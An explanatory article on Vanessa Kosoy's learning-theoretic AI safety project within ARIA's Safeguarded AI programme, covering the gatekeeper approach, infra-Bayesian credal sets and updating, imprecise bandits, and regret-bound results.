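# Vanessa Kosoy's Infra-Bayesian Learning Theory for ARIA's Safeguarded AI Programme

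## What was the ARIA project, and what was it asked to do?

"Learning-Theoretic AI Safety" was a mathematical research project that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that backs ambitious and uncertain science, began funding in 2024. It was led by Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. The project was a small part of Safeguarded AI, a programme with £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview. The programme's premise was that engineers should be able to check an AI system's safety against an explicit mathematical model of the environment where it will operate. Any such model leaves things out, and Kosoy's team wanted theorems about how well an agent can learn and act when its models are incomplete.

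ARIA's directory of *Safeguarded AI* theory teams lists Kosoy, David Manheim, Alexander Appel and Gergely Szucs as the project's members. The Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), a nonprofit in Israel, hosts the project. ARIA describes the aim broadly as foundations for the safe and reliable operation of AI systems, "particularly those that may reach or surpass human-level intelligence". It says the team would develop two theories, "ambiguous online learning" and "infra-bayesian regret bounds".

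In online learning, a learner makes a prediction, sees what happened, and moves on to the next round. Its mistakes count even while it is learning. ARIA describes "ambiguous" online learning as online learning "with partially-specified hypotheses", meaning descriptions of the world that leave some details open. Infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy and Appel's theory of agents that cannot settle on one probability distribution and instead reason with a set of them.

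The contractual arrangements were more complicated than ARIA's entry suggests. As ALTER (2024) explained, the contract was with AshGro, which sponsors projects such as this one. ALTER was a subcontractor that employed Kosoy, the principal investigator, and charged for a little of Manheim's time on management. Appel and Szucs worked for the American LTER (Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project, which AshGro also sponsors. ARIA's directory abbreviates the names of both the subcontractor and the LTER Project to ALTER.

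### Guaranteed-safe AI and the gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, usually known as davidad, designed the programme and was its first director. In its founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), he objected to the two usual ways of testing a powerful model before release. Evaluations give the model a finite list of prompts and count the unsafe answers. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst answer they can. Either method can uncover a problem, but a clean result gives little assurance about prompts and situations that nobody tried. Dalrymple wanted a bound on the probability of harm that holds across an infinite family of starting conditions.

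Approaches that aim at such a bound are called guaranteed-safe AI, and they have three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of the AI system's surroundings, including how the system's actions change them. A safety specification states, in the terms of that model, what must not happen and how small its probability must be. A verifier checks a proof that the system, operating inside the world model, meets the specification. For a controller that balances an electricity grid, one of Dalrymple's candidate applications, the world model would cover demand, generators and failing lines. The specification might cap the chance of a blackout over the next day, and the verifier would check a proof that the controller stays under the cap. Dalrymple's own example of a specification is subtler. It caps the probability that the controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it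 had done nothing.

All of this holds relative to the world model. If the grid can fail in a way that the modellers overlooked, the proof doesn't cover that failure. Dalrymple accepted this, so he wanted the models in a form that teams of people could read and audit.

Writing such models and proofs by hand would take far too long for most real systems, so Dalrymple proposed having the most capable AI models do most of the work, in an arrangement called a gatekeeper. Some would help experts write the world model and the specification. Others would search for proofs and record each one in a certificate, which a small, trusted program could check without relying on the AI that found the proof. A typical certificate would show that whenever condition A holds at one time, the probability of condition B at a later time is within a stated range. Training would also turn a powerful model into a controller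 simple enough to verify, and a more cautious backup controller would take over when verification failed.

### What the 2024 call asked of theorists

ARIA split the work into technical areas: TA1 for the modelling tools, TA2 for the machine learning and TA3 for applications. The theory strand, TA1.1, came first. ARIA invited proposals for it on 11 April 2024 and said in the call, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), that most of the programme's thesis depended on whether this strand made progress.

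The strand was meant to define languages, with exact grammar and meaning, in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. ARIA planned for the whole strand to produce a single dissertation-length definition of these languages, under one lead author whom ARIA would choose from the funded teams. ARIA's example of success was Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory from which the database language SQL developed.

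Kosoy's work fit the call because of how ARIA treated uncertainty. ARIA held that probability alone "lacks sufficient epistemological humility". A forecaster who gives a 3% chance of a line failure has committed to an exact number, and often nobody has grounds for one. ARIA therefore wanted world models that define classes of probabilistic models, and it counted a system as correct only if the probability of harm stays below a socially agreed limit for every model in the class. The languages had to combine ordinary randomness, partiality, and nondeterminism, where several outcomes are possible but have no probabilities assigned to them. Infra-Bayesianism starts from credal sets, which are convex sets of probability distributions. ARIA singled these out as "an elegant baseline combination" of randomness and nondeterminism, and it listed imprecise probability among the themes it would welcome.

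Kosoy's project still fit the call only loosely. Her team proposed a theory of learning, while most of the other teams in ARIA's directory proposed languages, logics or kinds of certificate, such as a calculus for random processes at Edinburgh and proof certificates for temporal logic at Birmingham. The call allowed for this, since ARIA did not expect any one team to address every requirement, or even to know all the listed concepts. ARIA asked each team for a problem "plausibly critical" to the strand as a whole.

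ARIA's demands on each project were correspondingly modest. Applicants had to state their problem using formal criteria that could in principle be encoded in a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical proofs), and compare two or three approaches to it. A project could succeed by proving that a construction had certain properties. At this stage, ARIA did not want software beyond small research prototypes. A team could change course after discussing it with the programme director. ARIA would survey all the teams confidentially twice a year, partly to find out whether they were using one another's results.

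ARIA set aside up to £3.5 million for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards; its list of theory projects now has 22 entries. It has not published Kosoy's share. The nearest public figure is in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an appeal for money to hire a third researcher, where Kosoy put spending over the previous year at about $400,000, from ARIA and four other funders combined. Some of that went to Kosoy personally rather than to the group.

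### The research agenda behind the project

Kosoy had worked on these questions for years before ARIA's call, as part of the learning-theoretic agenda. Its goal, set out in Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, which are systems that build sophisticated models of the world and use them to plan. With such a theory, researchers could prove that a particular AI design is aligned, or at least state this as a precise conjecture and gather evidence for it, as cryptographers do for the security of their codes.

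Kosoy does not expect proof to remove all doubt. A provably secure protocol does not protect someone who uses their birthday as a password, and a proof of alignment would be just as vulnerable to a false assumption. She thinks a proof would still help because people could then argue about a short list of stated assumptions, whereas an informal safety case is a chain of plausible steps, each of which may hide an error.

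Another reason, which Kosoy gave in an interview with Will Petillo, is that measurements of today's systems are a poor guide to future ones unless a theory explains them. Kosoy argued that a trend can hold for years and then break when systems enter a new regime or developers switch algorithms. The argument is a good one, but it also raises a problem for Kosoy's own programme. The leading systems run on deep learning, and Kosoy told Petillo that nobody has a good mathematical account of why deep learning works. A theory of agents could apply to those systems if someone develops such an account. Otherwise, it might lead to new algorithms that people do understand, or serve as a source of analogies, as when designers modelled deep Q-learning, a neural-network method, on a simpler algorithm with a proper theory.

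Kosoy's boldest argument is that any aspect of intelligent agency that researchers do not understand creates a dilemma. An AI that lacks it will probably be too weak to protect humanity from dangerous AI, but an AI that has it for reasons nobody can explain will probably be misaligned. The argument depends mainly on the second claim, which is open to dispute because doctors and engineers have often relied on things they could not explain. Kosoy answers that alignment is a small target, so designers are likely to miss it if they leave a significant factor unexplained.

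The agenda starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a description of the world, gives simpler programs more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Much of the agenda is an attempt to fix AIXI's faults. No computer can run it, and real agents have limited computing power. Its goals concern only its own observations, but real agents may care about things they never observe directly. It also does well on average over a vast range of imaginable worlds, which doesn't guarantee that it will do well in the world it is in. The ARIA project dealt mainly with this last fault, and explaining that work requires three terms from learning theory.

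A commuter has just moved to a new town. The train to work always takes 30 minutes. The bus takes 20 minutes on most days and 50 on others, and the commuter suspects that either rain or football matches cause the delays. Those two suspicions are the *hypothesis class*, the set of descriptions of the world that the learner considers. The situation is *realizable* if one of them is true. Suppose the cause is rain. Someone who knew this from the start would take the bus on dry days and the train on wet ones. The newcomer takes the bus on the first two wet mornings, losing 20 minutes each time, before realizing that rain is the cause. *Regret* is the total loss compared with the person who knew, here 40 minutes, or 12 seconds a day over 200 working days. A regret bound is a theorem that caps this loss whichever hypothesis in the class is true, and a useful one shows that the average loss per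 day shrinks towards zero over time.

In a real town, neither suspicion would be exactly right. Bus times also depend on roadworks, staff rotas and what every other commuter decides that morning, and no list of hypotheses that a person could work with would contain the full truth. Realizability then fails, so guarantees that assume it no longer apply. Kosoy regards this as normal for an agent in the real world, because an agent can only use hypotheses that it has enough computing power to work with. Learning theorists have a rich theory of such cases for plain prediction, but they know much less about reinforcement learning, where the learner's actions affect what happens next. The ARIA project addressed this gap by letting hypotheses be incomplete. For example, "On dry days the bus takes 20 minutes, and on wet days it may take any time at all" can be true even though it gives no prediction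 for wet days.

### From award to closure

ARIA planned to notify applicants on 10 July 2024 and to sign contracts within eight weeks. By the end of that year, ALTER was reporting substantive progress. ALTER (2025) announced that by mid-2025 Kosoy's group, now called the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), had become a separate organisation with new funding of its own. By then, Szucs had left to pursue interests outside mathematics and AI alignment, and Appel had presented a paper on regret bounds at COLT, a leading conference on learning theory. That paper and Kosoy's paper on ambiguous online learning correspond to the two goals in ARIA's description.

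Meanwhile, ARIA was changing the programme as Dalrymple came to expect faster AI progress. Kosoy had told Petillo that AI capable of threatening human existence was probably still multiple decades away, which would leave time for theory. But in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview of 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than expected. ARIA had been about to choose a team for the main phase of TA2, to train specialised AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the necessary skills, and told colleagues that the most likely number of winning teams was zero. After ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not simply stop, they stopped. ARIA instead widened TA1 from the control of physical systems to a general toolkit for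 mathematical assurance, with uses including software and hardware verification.

Dalrymple then stepped down after almost three years as director. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, is now Programme Director, and Dalrymple has stayed on as Technical Advisor. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), dated 30 April, describes the handover as recent.

In May 2026, Ammann confirmed in a second programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that ARIA had cancelled TA2 and moved its £18 million to TA1. TA2 now refers to applications, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and turned the programme towards making society more resilient. The theory strand still has to produce a reference definition of modelling languages that accommodate uncertainty to which nobody can attach probabilities. Ammann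 expects the foundations to come from category theory and diagrams, and the programme to end in late 2027.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list now marks Learning-Theoretic AI Safety as "Closed", along with six more of the 22 theory projects. ARIA gives no reason and has published nothing that describes the project as cancelled. The dates are consistent with the project ending as planned, since the call offered funding only until September 2025, two months before the pivot, and required existing teams to submit a new proposal for funding after that. When Ammann took over, ARIA stated that contracts, funding and objectives in TA1 would not change.

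Kosoy's group has continued its work. According to ALTER (2026), it has support until about the end of 2027 from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and from "AISI / ARIA" (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute). ARIA lists the project as closed, and ALTER does not explain how this fits with ARIA's continued support.

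## How does infra-Bayesianism handle a world too complex to model?

A Bayesian agent spreads its belief over a list of hypotheses, each of which gives an exact probability to everything that could happen, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. Its guarantees depend on realizability, the assumption that one of the hypotheses is true. Limited computing power is one reason this assumption fails. Another is that an agent inside the world it predicts would need a hypothesis that describes the agent itself, and probably other agents just as complicated. Kosoy told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the problem comes up as soon as an agent reasons about improving itself, because it has no perfect model of itself. There is also a logical obstacle, because an agent that could predict its own next action exactly could adopt the policy of doing the opposite.

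A longer list doesn't solve this. Gelb (2025) points out in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory imply that an agent cannot treat every environment as possible, so any prior leaves some out.

In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, David Matolcsi (2023) showed how badly a seemingly good learner can do in an environment that its prior left out. In a version of his example, an agent watches a light that is either on or off, and each round it chooses between an action with no loss and one with a loss of 1. Under all its hypotheses, the light's state doesn't depend on earlier rounds. Suppose the agent's policy is to take the action with a loss of 1 as long as the light strictly alternates, and never again once the pattern breaks. Under every hypothesis the pattern soon breaks, so the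 policy has very low regret. But if the light always alternates, the agent loses 1 every round forever. Matolcsi concedes that the example is contrived, but the regret bound allows such a policy.

Kosoy's remedy is to use incomplete hypotheses, like the one about buses on dry days. Suppose that in an endless string of bits, the even-numbered bits are fair coin flips and the odd ones come from a process far too complicated to model. A Bayesian who treats the odd bits as coin flips too is probably wrong about them. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead hold the set of all distributions in which the even bits are fair flips, whatever the odd bits do. The true distribution is in that set, and the agent can use the even bits without understanding the odd ones. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explained that a Bayesian guarantee generally requires the prior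 to allow for whatever can really happen. With a set, the environment only has to lie somewhere inside it.

Bayesian methods can still handle some such problems. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method behind AIXI, learns a fixed rule such as "every even bit is 0", even when no program can generate the odd bits. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved this in 2011 for a version of the method. But Matolcsi knew of no proof for the case where the even bits are random with a fixed probability, and thought that such a basic ability shouldn't depend on a hard theorem.

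### Credal sets and the maximin rule

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduces sets of distributions through the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportions. People typically value a $100 bet on red the same as a $100 bet on black from the same urn, but they value both bets less when the ball comes from the unknown urn. No single probability explains this, because if red has probability q, the two bets are worth 100q and 100(1 − q) dollars, which add up to $100 for either urn.

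A credal set can explain it. Suppose all the agent knows about the unknown urn is that the chance of red lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Its credal set K contains every distribution in that range, and it values an action a by the worst of them:

V(a) = min over P in K of E_P[r(a, s)]

Here s is the unknown state of the world, r(a, s) is the reward for taking action a in that state, and E_P is the average under the distribution P. The agent picks the action with the highest V(a), which is the maximin rule. The worst case is a 0.3 chance of red for a bet on red and a 0.7 chance of red for a bet on black, so each bet is worth $30. For the known urn, the set contains only 0.5, so either bet is worth $50.

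Under this rule, unlike in Bayesian decision theory, randomizing can help. If the agent flips a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, it wins with probability 0.5 whatever the urn contains, which raises its worst-case expected payoff from $30 to $50. This works only if the contents of the urn can't depend on how the coin lands.

A credal set is by definition closed and convex, meaning that it includes its limit points and every mixture of its members. This requirement doesn't change any decisions. Suppose the chance of red is either exactly 0.3 or exactly 0.7, so that a bet on red is worth either $30 or $70. An even mixture of the two gives a chance of 0.5, which makes the bet worth $50. The value of a mixture always lies between the values of its ingredients, so adding mixtures never lowers the minimum. Adding limit points doesn't either. Two sets with the same closed convex hull therefore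 lead to the same decisions, so theorists can simply work with the hull.

### Sticking to a plan after new information

Researchers had studied sets of probabilities for decades, under the name imprecise probability. Kosoy and Appel added a way to update these sets that suits an agent acting over many steps. They published it in a sequence of posts in August 2020, according to *Infra-Bayesianism*, LessWrong's index of writing on the theory.

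A third urn shows a problem with the obvious way to update a credal set, which is to condition each distribution in it on the evidence, as a Bayesian would. The urn holds 40 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent gets $100 without betting. If not, the agent bets on red or black and wins $100 if the bet is correct.

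Let y be the probability of yellow, which can be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. A plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow. This has probability 0.6 whatever y is, so the plan is worth $60. A plan to bet on red wins with probability 0.4 + y, which is worth $40 in the worst case, so before the draw the agent plans to bet on black.

The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. If it conditions each distribution separately, the chance of black becomes (0.6 − y)/(1 − y), which is zero when y is 0.6. The chance of red becomes 0.4/(1 − y), which is never below 0.4. The agent therefore switches to red, even though it had planned for this news. An agent that predictably switches secures $40 from the game when it could have secured $60.

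The mistake is in the worst case for black. If y is 0.6, there are no black balls, but there are 60 yellow ones. The agent therefore had a 60% chance of free money, which conditioning leaves out of the calculation.

Kosoy and Appel keep it by replacing each distribution with a pair (m, b). The measure m works like a probability distribution, except that its total need not be 1. The constant b records expected reward from branches that the agent can no longer reach. A pair's value for a plan is the plan's reward averaged under m, plus b, and the agent still takes the minimum over all the pairs. Suppose the agent learns that the event L has happened, and let g be the reward it would have received in each case outside L. With rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1, the update is:

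(m, b) → (1/p) × (m within L, b + m(g outside L) − c)

The term "m within L" is what remains of m after deleting everything outside L, and m(g outside L) is the expected reward from the deleted part. The number c is the smallest value of b + m(g outside L) across the set. To get p, the agent works out the guaranteed value if everything in L paid 1, and subtracts the guaranteed value if everything in L paid 0. Both c and p are the same for every pair, so they only rescale the answer and cannot change which plan is best. (If p is zero, nothing the agent does within L affects the guarantee, and the update is undefined.)

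In the urn game, b starts at 0. After the announcement, m has weight 0.4 on red and 0.6 − y on black, and b becomes y because the agent would have received $100 on yellow. Here c is 0 and p is 1. A bet on black is worth 0.6 − y + y = 0.6, and a bet on red is worth 0.4 + y, which is 0.4 at worst.

| Bet | Value before the draw | After conditioning each distribution | After the infra-Bayesian update |
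|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| Red | $40 | $40 | $40 |

If yellow had paid nothing, the constant would be zero and the agent would bet on red, as it would have planned from the start. This consistency matters in a learning problem because regret is measured over the whole run, so a learner that abandons its plans can lose the guarantee it began with.

An agent can also hold several hypotheses, each a set of distributions with its own prior weight. To update, the agent multiplies each weight by that hypothesis's p and rescales the weights to add up to 1. When every set contains a single distribution, p is the probability of L, and the update follows Bayes' theorem. In general, though, the agent needs to know g before it can update, so its new beliefs depend on what it stood to gain if L had not occurred. This means that an infra-Bayesian agent, unlike a Bayesian one, can't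 keep its beliefs separate from its goals.

### Learning when hypotheses are incomplete

Having an update rule does not guarantee that an agent can learn at a reasonable speed. Kosoy studied learning speed in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem dated 10 May 2024. Matolcsi had mentioned the then unpublished results in February 2023, and the thesis is dated two months before ARIA planned to announce its awards, so Kosoy brought this work to the project.

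In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms, after the levers on slot machines, and each choice brings a reward. In the standard version each arm has a fixed, unknown reward distribution. In Kosoy's version each arm has a fixed, unknown credal set. On every round the outcome comes from some distribution in the chosen arm's set, and an imaginary adversary picks which one, knowing everything that has happened so far. A hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. Regret over N rounds compares the agent with someone who knew the true sets:

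Regret(N) = N × V* − (the agent's expected total reward against the worst adversary)

V* is the maximin value of the best arm, the most that anyone could guarantee per round.

Kosoy's main example is a city that chooses its traffic light timings each day. In a toy version, residents of one neighbourhood drive to either the beach or the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. Each arm is a choice of red and green light lengths at the two crossings, and the reward is minus the total time that drivers spend waiting. A light that is red for 40 seconds of every minute stops two drivers in three, for 20 seconds on average, so the mean wait is about 13 seconds. The city assumes that traffic on the crossing road has a fixed average, and that beach and cinema trips together do too, but it has to learn both averages. The hypotheses don't specify how residents divide their trips between the beach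 and the cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves.

Standard bandit theory doesn't apply, because the split follows no fixed distribution. Another branch of the theory lets rewards change arbitrarily from day to day, but with infinitely many arms it requires the reward to vary regularly from one arm to the next. Drivers might violate this by changing their habits abruptly when a red light passes some length. In Kosoy's version, only the credal set has to vary regularly. However, its benchmark is the best guarantee, which is weaker than the best fixed setting for what drivers actually did. In the toy city, the best guarantee comes from making the average wait the same on the beach and cinema routes, because then it doesn't matter which one people choose.

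The thesis's algorithm, IUCB, extends a classic method called UCB (upper confidence bound). UCB scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the arm more often, and plays the arm with the highest score. If the optimistic score is right, the agent does well. If it is wrong, the agent learns something, and it can't be wrong in that way very often. IUCB applies the same optimism to whole hypotheses:

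1. The agent keeps a confidence set of hypotheses that fit the data so far. In the city, these are pairs of possible traffic averages.
2. It finds the hypothesis in the set with the highest maximin value, and the arm that achieves this value.
3. It plays that arm for a run of rounds and records the full outcomes (here, the traffic on each road) as well as the rewards.
4. If the outcomes contradict the hypothesis, the agent shrinks the confidence set and chooses again.

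While the outcomes agree with the chosen hypothesis, the agent's average reward is at least about as high as that hypothesis's maximin value. That value is at least as high as the true hypothesis's maximin value, as long as the true hypothesis is still in the confidence set. The agent may therefore keep using a false hypothesis for a long time without its average reward falling much below the true hypothesis's maximin value.

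Kosoy proved that IUCB's regret grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors. If the city runs the algorithm for 100 times as many days, the cap on total regret rises about tenfold, so the cap on average daily regret falls to about a tenth. When the best arm beats its rivals by a clear margin, suitably defined, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of N. Appel and Kosoy improved on the thesis's bounds in 2025.

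The theorem covers a narrower range of cases than the general definition suggests, because each credal set must be defined by linear equations about average outcomes. "Beach and cinema trips add up to 0.6 on average" qualifies, but "between 0.5 and 0.7" doesn't, so the theorem doesn't cover the Ellsberg urn with its range of 0.3 to 0.7. Kosoy adopted the restriction because it makes the proof much easier, and also found that some simple problems without it have provably poor regret. The bound concerns how many rounds the agent needs, and the thesis leaves open how much computing time the agent needs. A bandit also has no lasting state that the agent's choices can change, whereas in a real city a new road layout stays in place.

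### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

People new to the maximin rule often object that planning for the worst is paranoid, because almost anything could go wrong tomorrow and an agent that took every possible disaster seriously would be too cautious to do even ordinary things.

The agent evaluates each plan by its worst case within each hypothesis, then averages those values across hypotheses, weighted by their prior. A hypothesis under which disaster strikes whatever the agent does lowers every plan's value equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. If disaster is likely under a hypothesis but easy precautions help a little, that hypothesis does affect the choice, in proportion to its prior weight and how much the precautions help.

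Low regret also requires an agent to take advantage of a world that is more favorable than the worst case. The regret bound applies to every true hypothesis in the class, and several can be true at once. Suppose the unknown urn contains 65 red balls, and the agent bets on it repeatedly, with the ball replaced after each draw. It is true that the chance of red is between 0.3 and 0.7, which guarantees an average of $30 per bet on red. It is also true that the chance is between 0.6 and 0.7, which guarantees $60. A learner with low regret on both hypotheses must average about $60 or more per bet in the long run. It can miss out only on favorable conditions that none of its hypotheses describe.

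Another objection is that nothing forces an agent to use the minimum rather than the best case or something in between. Kosoy defended the minimum on AXRP by saying that if the environment is anywhere inside the set, the agent gets at least the expected reward it planned for. A best-case rule doesn't guarantee this. That is a good reason to use the minimum in safety work, where people want such a guarantee, but it doesn't show that every rational agent must reason this way.

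### What low regret still allows

Matolcsi, who studied the theory for several months under Kosoy's mentorship, raised a more serious problem. He judged its current guarantees for general environments "pretty weak", though he accepted that they improve on the classical ones.

The improvement shows up when the light follows a complicated pattern. Suppose it is on only in rounds whose number is square-free, meaning not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1. No simple hypothesis captures the whole pattern, so a classical learner can have a harmful habit that only this pattern triggers. An infra-Bayesian learner can hold the partial hypothesis "the light is off in every round divisible by 4 or 9". Suppose the learner dislikes the light, and an adversary wants to hurt the learner while obeying this rule. The adversary could keep the light on in about 67% of rounds. If it produces the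 square-free pattern instead, the light is on in only about 61% of rounds, but the pattern triggers the harmful habit every time. The adversary does more harm this way, so a learner with low regret on this hypothesis can't have the habit.

The argument works only because the partial hypothesis accounts for nearly all the rounds when the light is off. When much more goes well than any hypothesis explains, the protection disappears. Matolcsi illustrated this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. The rain stops, and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. None of its hypotheses guaranteed either event, and together they are worth more to the agent than avoiding a burn. If it now touches the stove, it still does better than its worst case, so its regret stays low and the theorem doesn't rule out this choice.

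Kosoy replied in the comments that an agent would touch the stove only to explore, because touching it does some good under some plausible hypothesis, and that any learner has to explore. Matolcsi answered that the agent in the story had finished exploring, and that a change in the weather shouldn't cancel what it had learned. Kosoy accepted that the regret bound alone doesn't rule the behaviour out, but argued that there is no reason a natural algorithm such as UCB would behave this way. Kosoy then proposed a stricter standard, under which the agent's policy must also be the best one when a little random noise disturbs the world. Kosoy soon withdrew it because two true hypotheses, one more detailed than the other, can have different best policies, and the agent can't follow both. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may never be entitled to say that it has learned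 the stove always burns.

Kosoy has a point about how sensible algorithms behave, and Matolcsi has one about what the theorem proves. Matolcsi's point matters more for a safety guarantee, because the purpose of a proof is to avoid having to assume that the algorithm will behave sensibly.

Matolcsi also considered fixing this by adding hypotheses such as "everything unrelated to the stove costs me at most this much on average". But it is hard to specify the period for the average. If it is a fixed number of rounds, every such hypothesis is false in a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck. If it is the agent's whole life, the hypothesis changes with the length of that life, which the definition of learning doesn't allow. The remaining hope is to find a prior rich enough to explain most good fortune and simple enough to compute with. Kosoy thinks one very likely exists, citing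 deep learning, where simple algorithms do well in many different domains, but Matolcsi was sceptical.

Neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of traps, which are mistakes that the agent can never undo. If one of two doors leads to permanent disaster and the agent can't tell which, no policy has low regret in both cases. Learning theorists usually assume there are no traps, but Matolcsi pointed out that the real world is full of them, most notably death.

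In a broader review published the same day, Matolcsi complained that the theory had many definitions and few results, though he thought the output impressive for what was mostly two people's work. He advised newcomers to try the underlying problems themselves before studying Kosoy's solution. More fundamentally, he doubted that dangerous AI systems will resemble any ideal agent closely enough for the mathematics to matter. He wrote that Napoleon had goals and changed his mind when he saw new evidence, but that knowing precisely how Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents differ would not have helped the British generals predict his movements.

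## What did the project prove?

Each of the project's two goals led to a paper, and both papers acknowledge ARIA's support. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) worked out how quickly an agent can learn to act well when its hypotheses are sets of distributions. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) counted the mistakes a learner has to make when it predicts a set of possible outcomes without using probabilities.

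Kosoy's thesis had already given a regret bound for one kind of bandit. Appel and Kosoy wanted a theory for hypothesis classes in general, including problems where each of an agent's actions changes its situation. They started from the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced in 2021 for hypotheses that give exact probabilities.

### What information costs

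Suppose a gambler has two slot machines. The first pays $1 in half of all plays. The gambler believes the second pays $1 in 40% of plays, but under a rival hypothesis it pays in 70%. If the rival hypothesis is true and the gambler never tries the second machine, they earn on average 20 cents a round less than they could and never find out. If the gambler's belief is true, playing the second machine in 2% of rounds costs an average of only 0.2 cents a round. In either case, the results of those plays will eventually show which hypothesis is right.

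The decision-estimation coefficient measures this loss. The learner has an estimate M̄ of what each action leads to, and it picks a distribution p over actions. An imaginary opponent then picks a hypothesis under which p has high regret. The opponent may use only hypotheses that the learner could barely tell apart from M̄ by taking actions drawn from p, since the learner will soon rule out the others. The coefficient is the regret per round when the learner chooses p to make the opponent's best choice as harmless as possible.

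A number ε limits how much the hypothesis may differ from M̄. The usual measure is squared Hellinger distance, which reflects how easily two distributions can be told apart from data. This squared distance is about 0.047 between the two accounts of the uncertain machine, so playing that machine in 2% of rounds gives an average of about 0.0009 per round. If ε² is just below that average, the opponent can't use the rival hypothesis, and the coefficient is about 0.2 cents.

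Appel and Kosoy adapted this to credal sets. They measure distance only from an estimate to a hypothesis, and the distance is zero whenever the estimate lies inside the hypothesis's set, because data that fit the estimate won't refute the hypothesis. For example, an estimate that an urn gives red with probability 0.5 is at distance zero from the hypothesis that the probability is between 0.3 and 0.7. They also calculate the learner's reward from the estimate, because the real environment may give much more reward than a hypothesis's worst case.

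They called their version "fuzzy" because it softens the cutoff at ε. With a sharp cutoff, they could prove nothing about hypotheses just beyond it. In the fuzzy version the opponent can still use such a hypothesis, but at a reduced weight. If its squared distance is twice the limit, half of its regret counts. The definition is:

dec_ε(H, M̄) = min over p, max over μ of E[V_M − f_M̄(a)], subject to E[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε²

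Here M is a hypothesis in the class H, V_M is its maximin value, f_M̄(a) is the reward the estimate gives for action a, and D is the one-directional distance. The averages are over actions drawn from p and hypotheses weighted by μ, where the weights may sum to less than 1.

### From estimates to decisions

The algorithm that uses this coefficient is called Estimations to Decisions, or E2D. On each round:

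1. An estimator uses the results so far to predict the outcome of every action.
2. E2D finds the distribution over actions that achieves the minimum in the formula, considering only hypotheses that it hasn't ruled out.
3. It draws an action from this distribution and observes the outcome.
4. It rules out any hypothesis whose total distance from the estimates exceeds the estimator's proven error limit.

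An estimator that averages past outcomes may overestimate rewards on every round, because the environment can keep changing its behaviour. Appel and Kosoy instead built one that imitates a prediction market, drawing partly on work by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues about reasoning under logical uncertainty. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some starting wealth. The market's odds are the estimate, and a bettor bets against them when they fall outside the set its hypothesis allows. The algorithm chooses odds that keep the bettors' total wealth the same whatever happens.

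If a hypothesis is true and the odds keep falling outside its set, the bettor for that hypothesis makes a reliable profit. The bettor can't own more than all the money in the market, so the odds can't stay outside the set for long. With a million hypotheses, there is a 99% chance that the total squared distance between the odds and a true hypothesis's set stays below about 19, however many rounds there are.

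But odds inside the right set can still mislead the agent. In Appel and Kosoy's example, a true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 from an arm. The arm pays 0.8, but the estimate is always 0.9. That estimate is consistent with the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's bettor has nothing to bet against, and the agent keeps choosing the arm expecting 0.9 and getting 0.8. This can't happen when each hypothesis is a single distribution, because an estimate close to the truth then gives roughly the right reward.

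Appel and Kosoy therefore added a pessimistic bettor, which always bets that rewards will be lower than the market's estimate. In a run of 10,000 rounds, it starts with about half the money, and its money grows by about 0.08% each time the estimate is 0.9 and the arm's reward is 0.8. After about 830 such rounds it would own everything, so the estimate must fall before then.

Their main theorem combines these parts. Over T rounds, whichever hypothesis in the class is true:

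Regret(T) ≤ 2T × dec_ε(H) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T)

Here dec_ε(H) is the coefficient for the worst-case estimate, β caps the estimator's total error, α caps its total overestimation of rewards, and δ is the allowed probability that a cap fails. For a finite class, the market estimator's β hardly grows with T, and its α grows roughly as √T. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, the first term also grows roughly as √T. Setting δ to 1/√T keeps the last term at order √T, so total regret is of order √T apart from logarithmic factors.

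### Better bounds for two problems

The bound for robust linear bandits in Kosoy's thesis grew as Z², where Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses. The new theory improves this to Z, as in the classical theory of linear bandits. Both bounds also contain a factor that becomes large when a hypothesis's set meets the edge of the space of distributions at a shallow angle.

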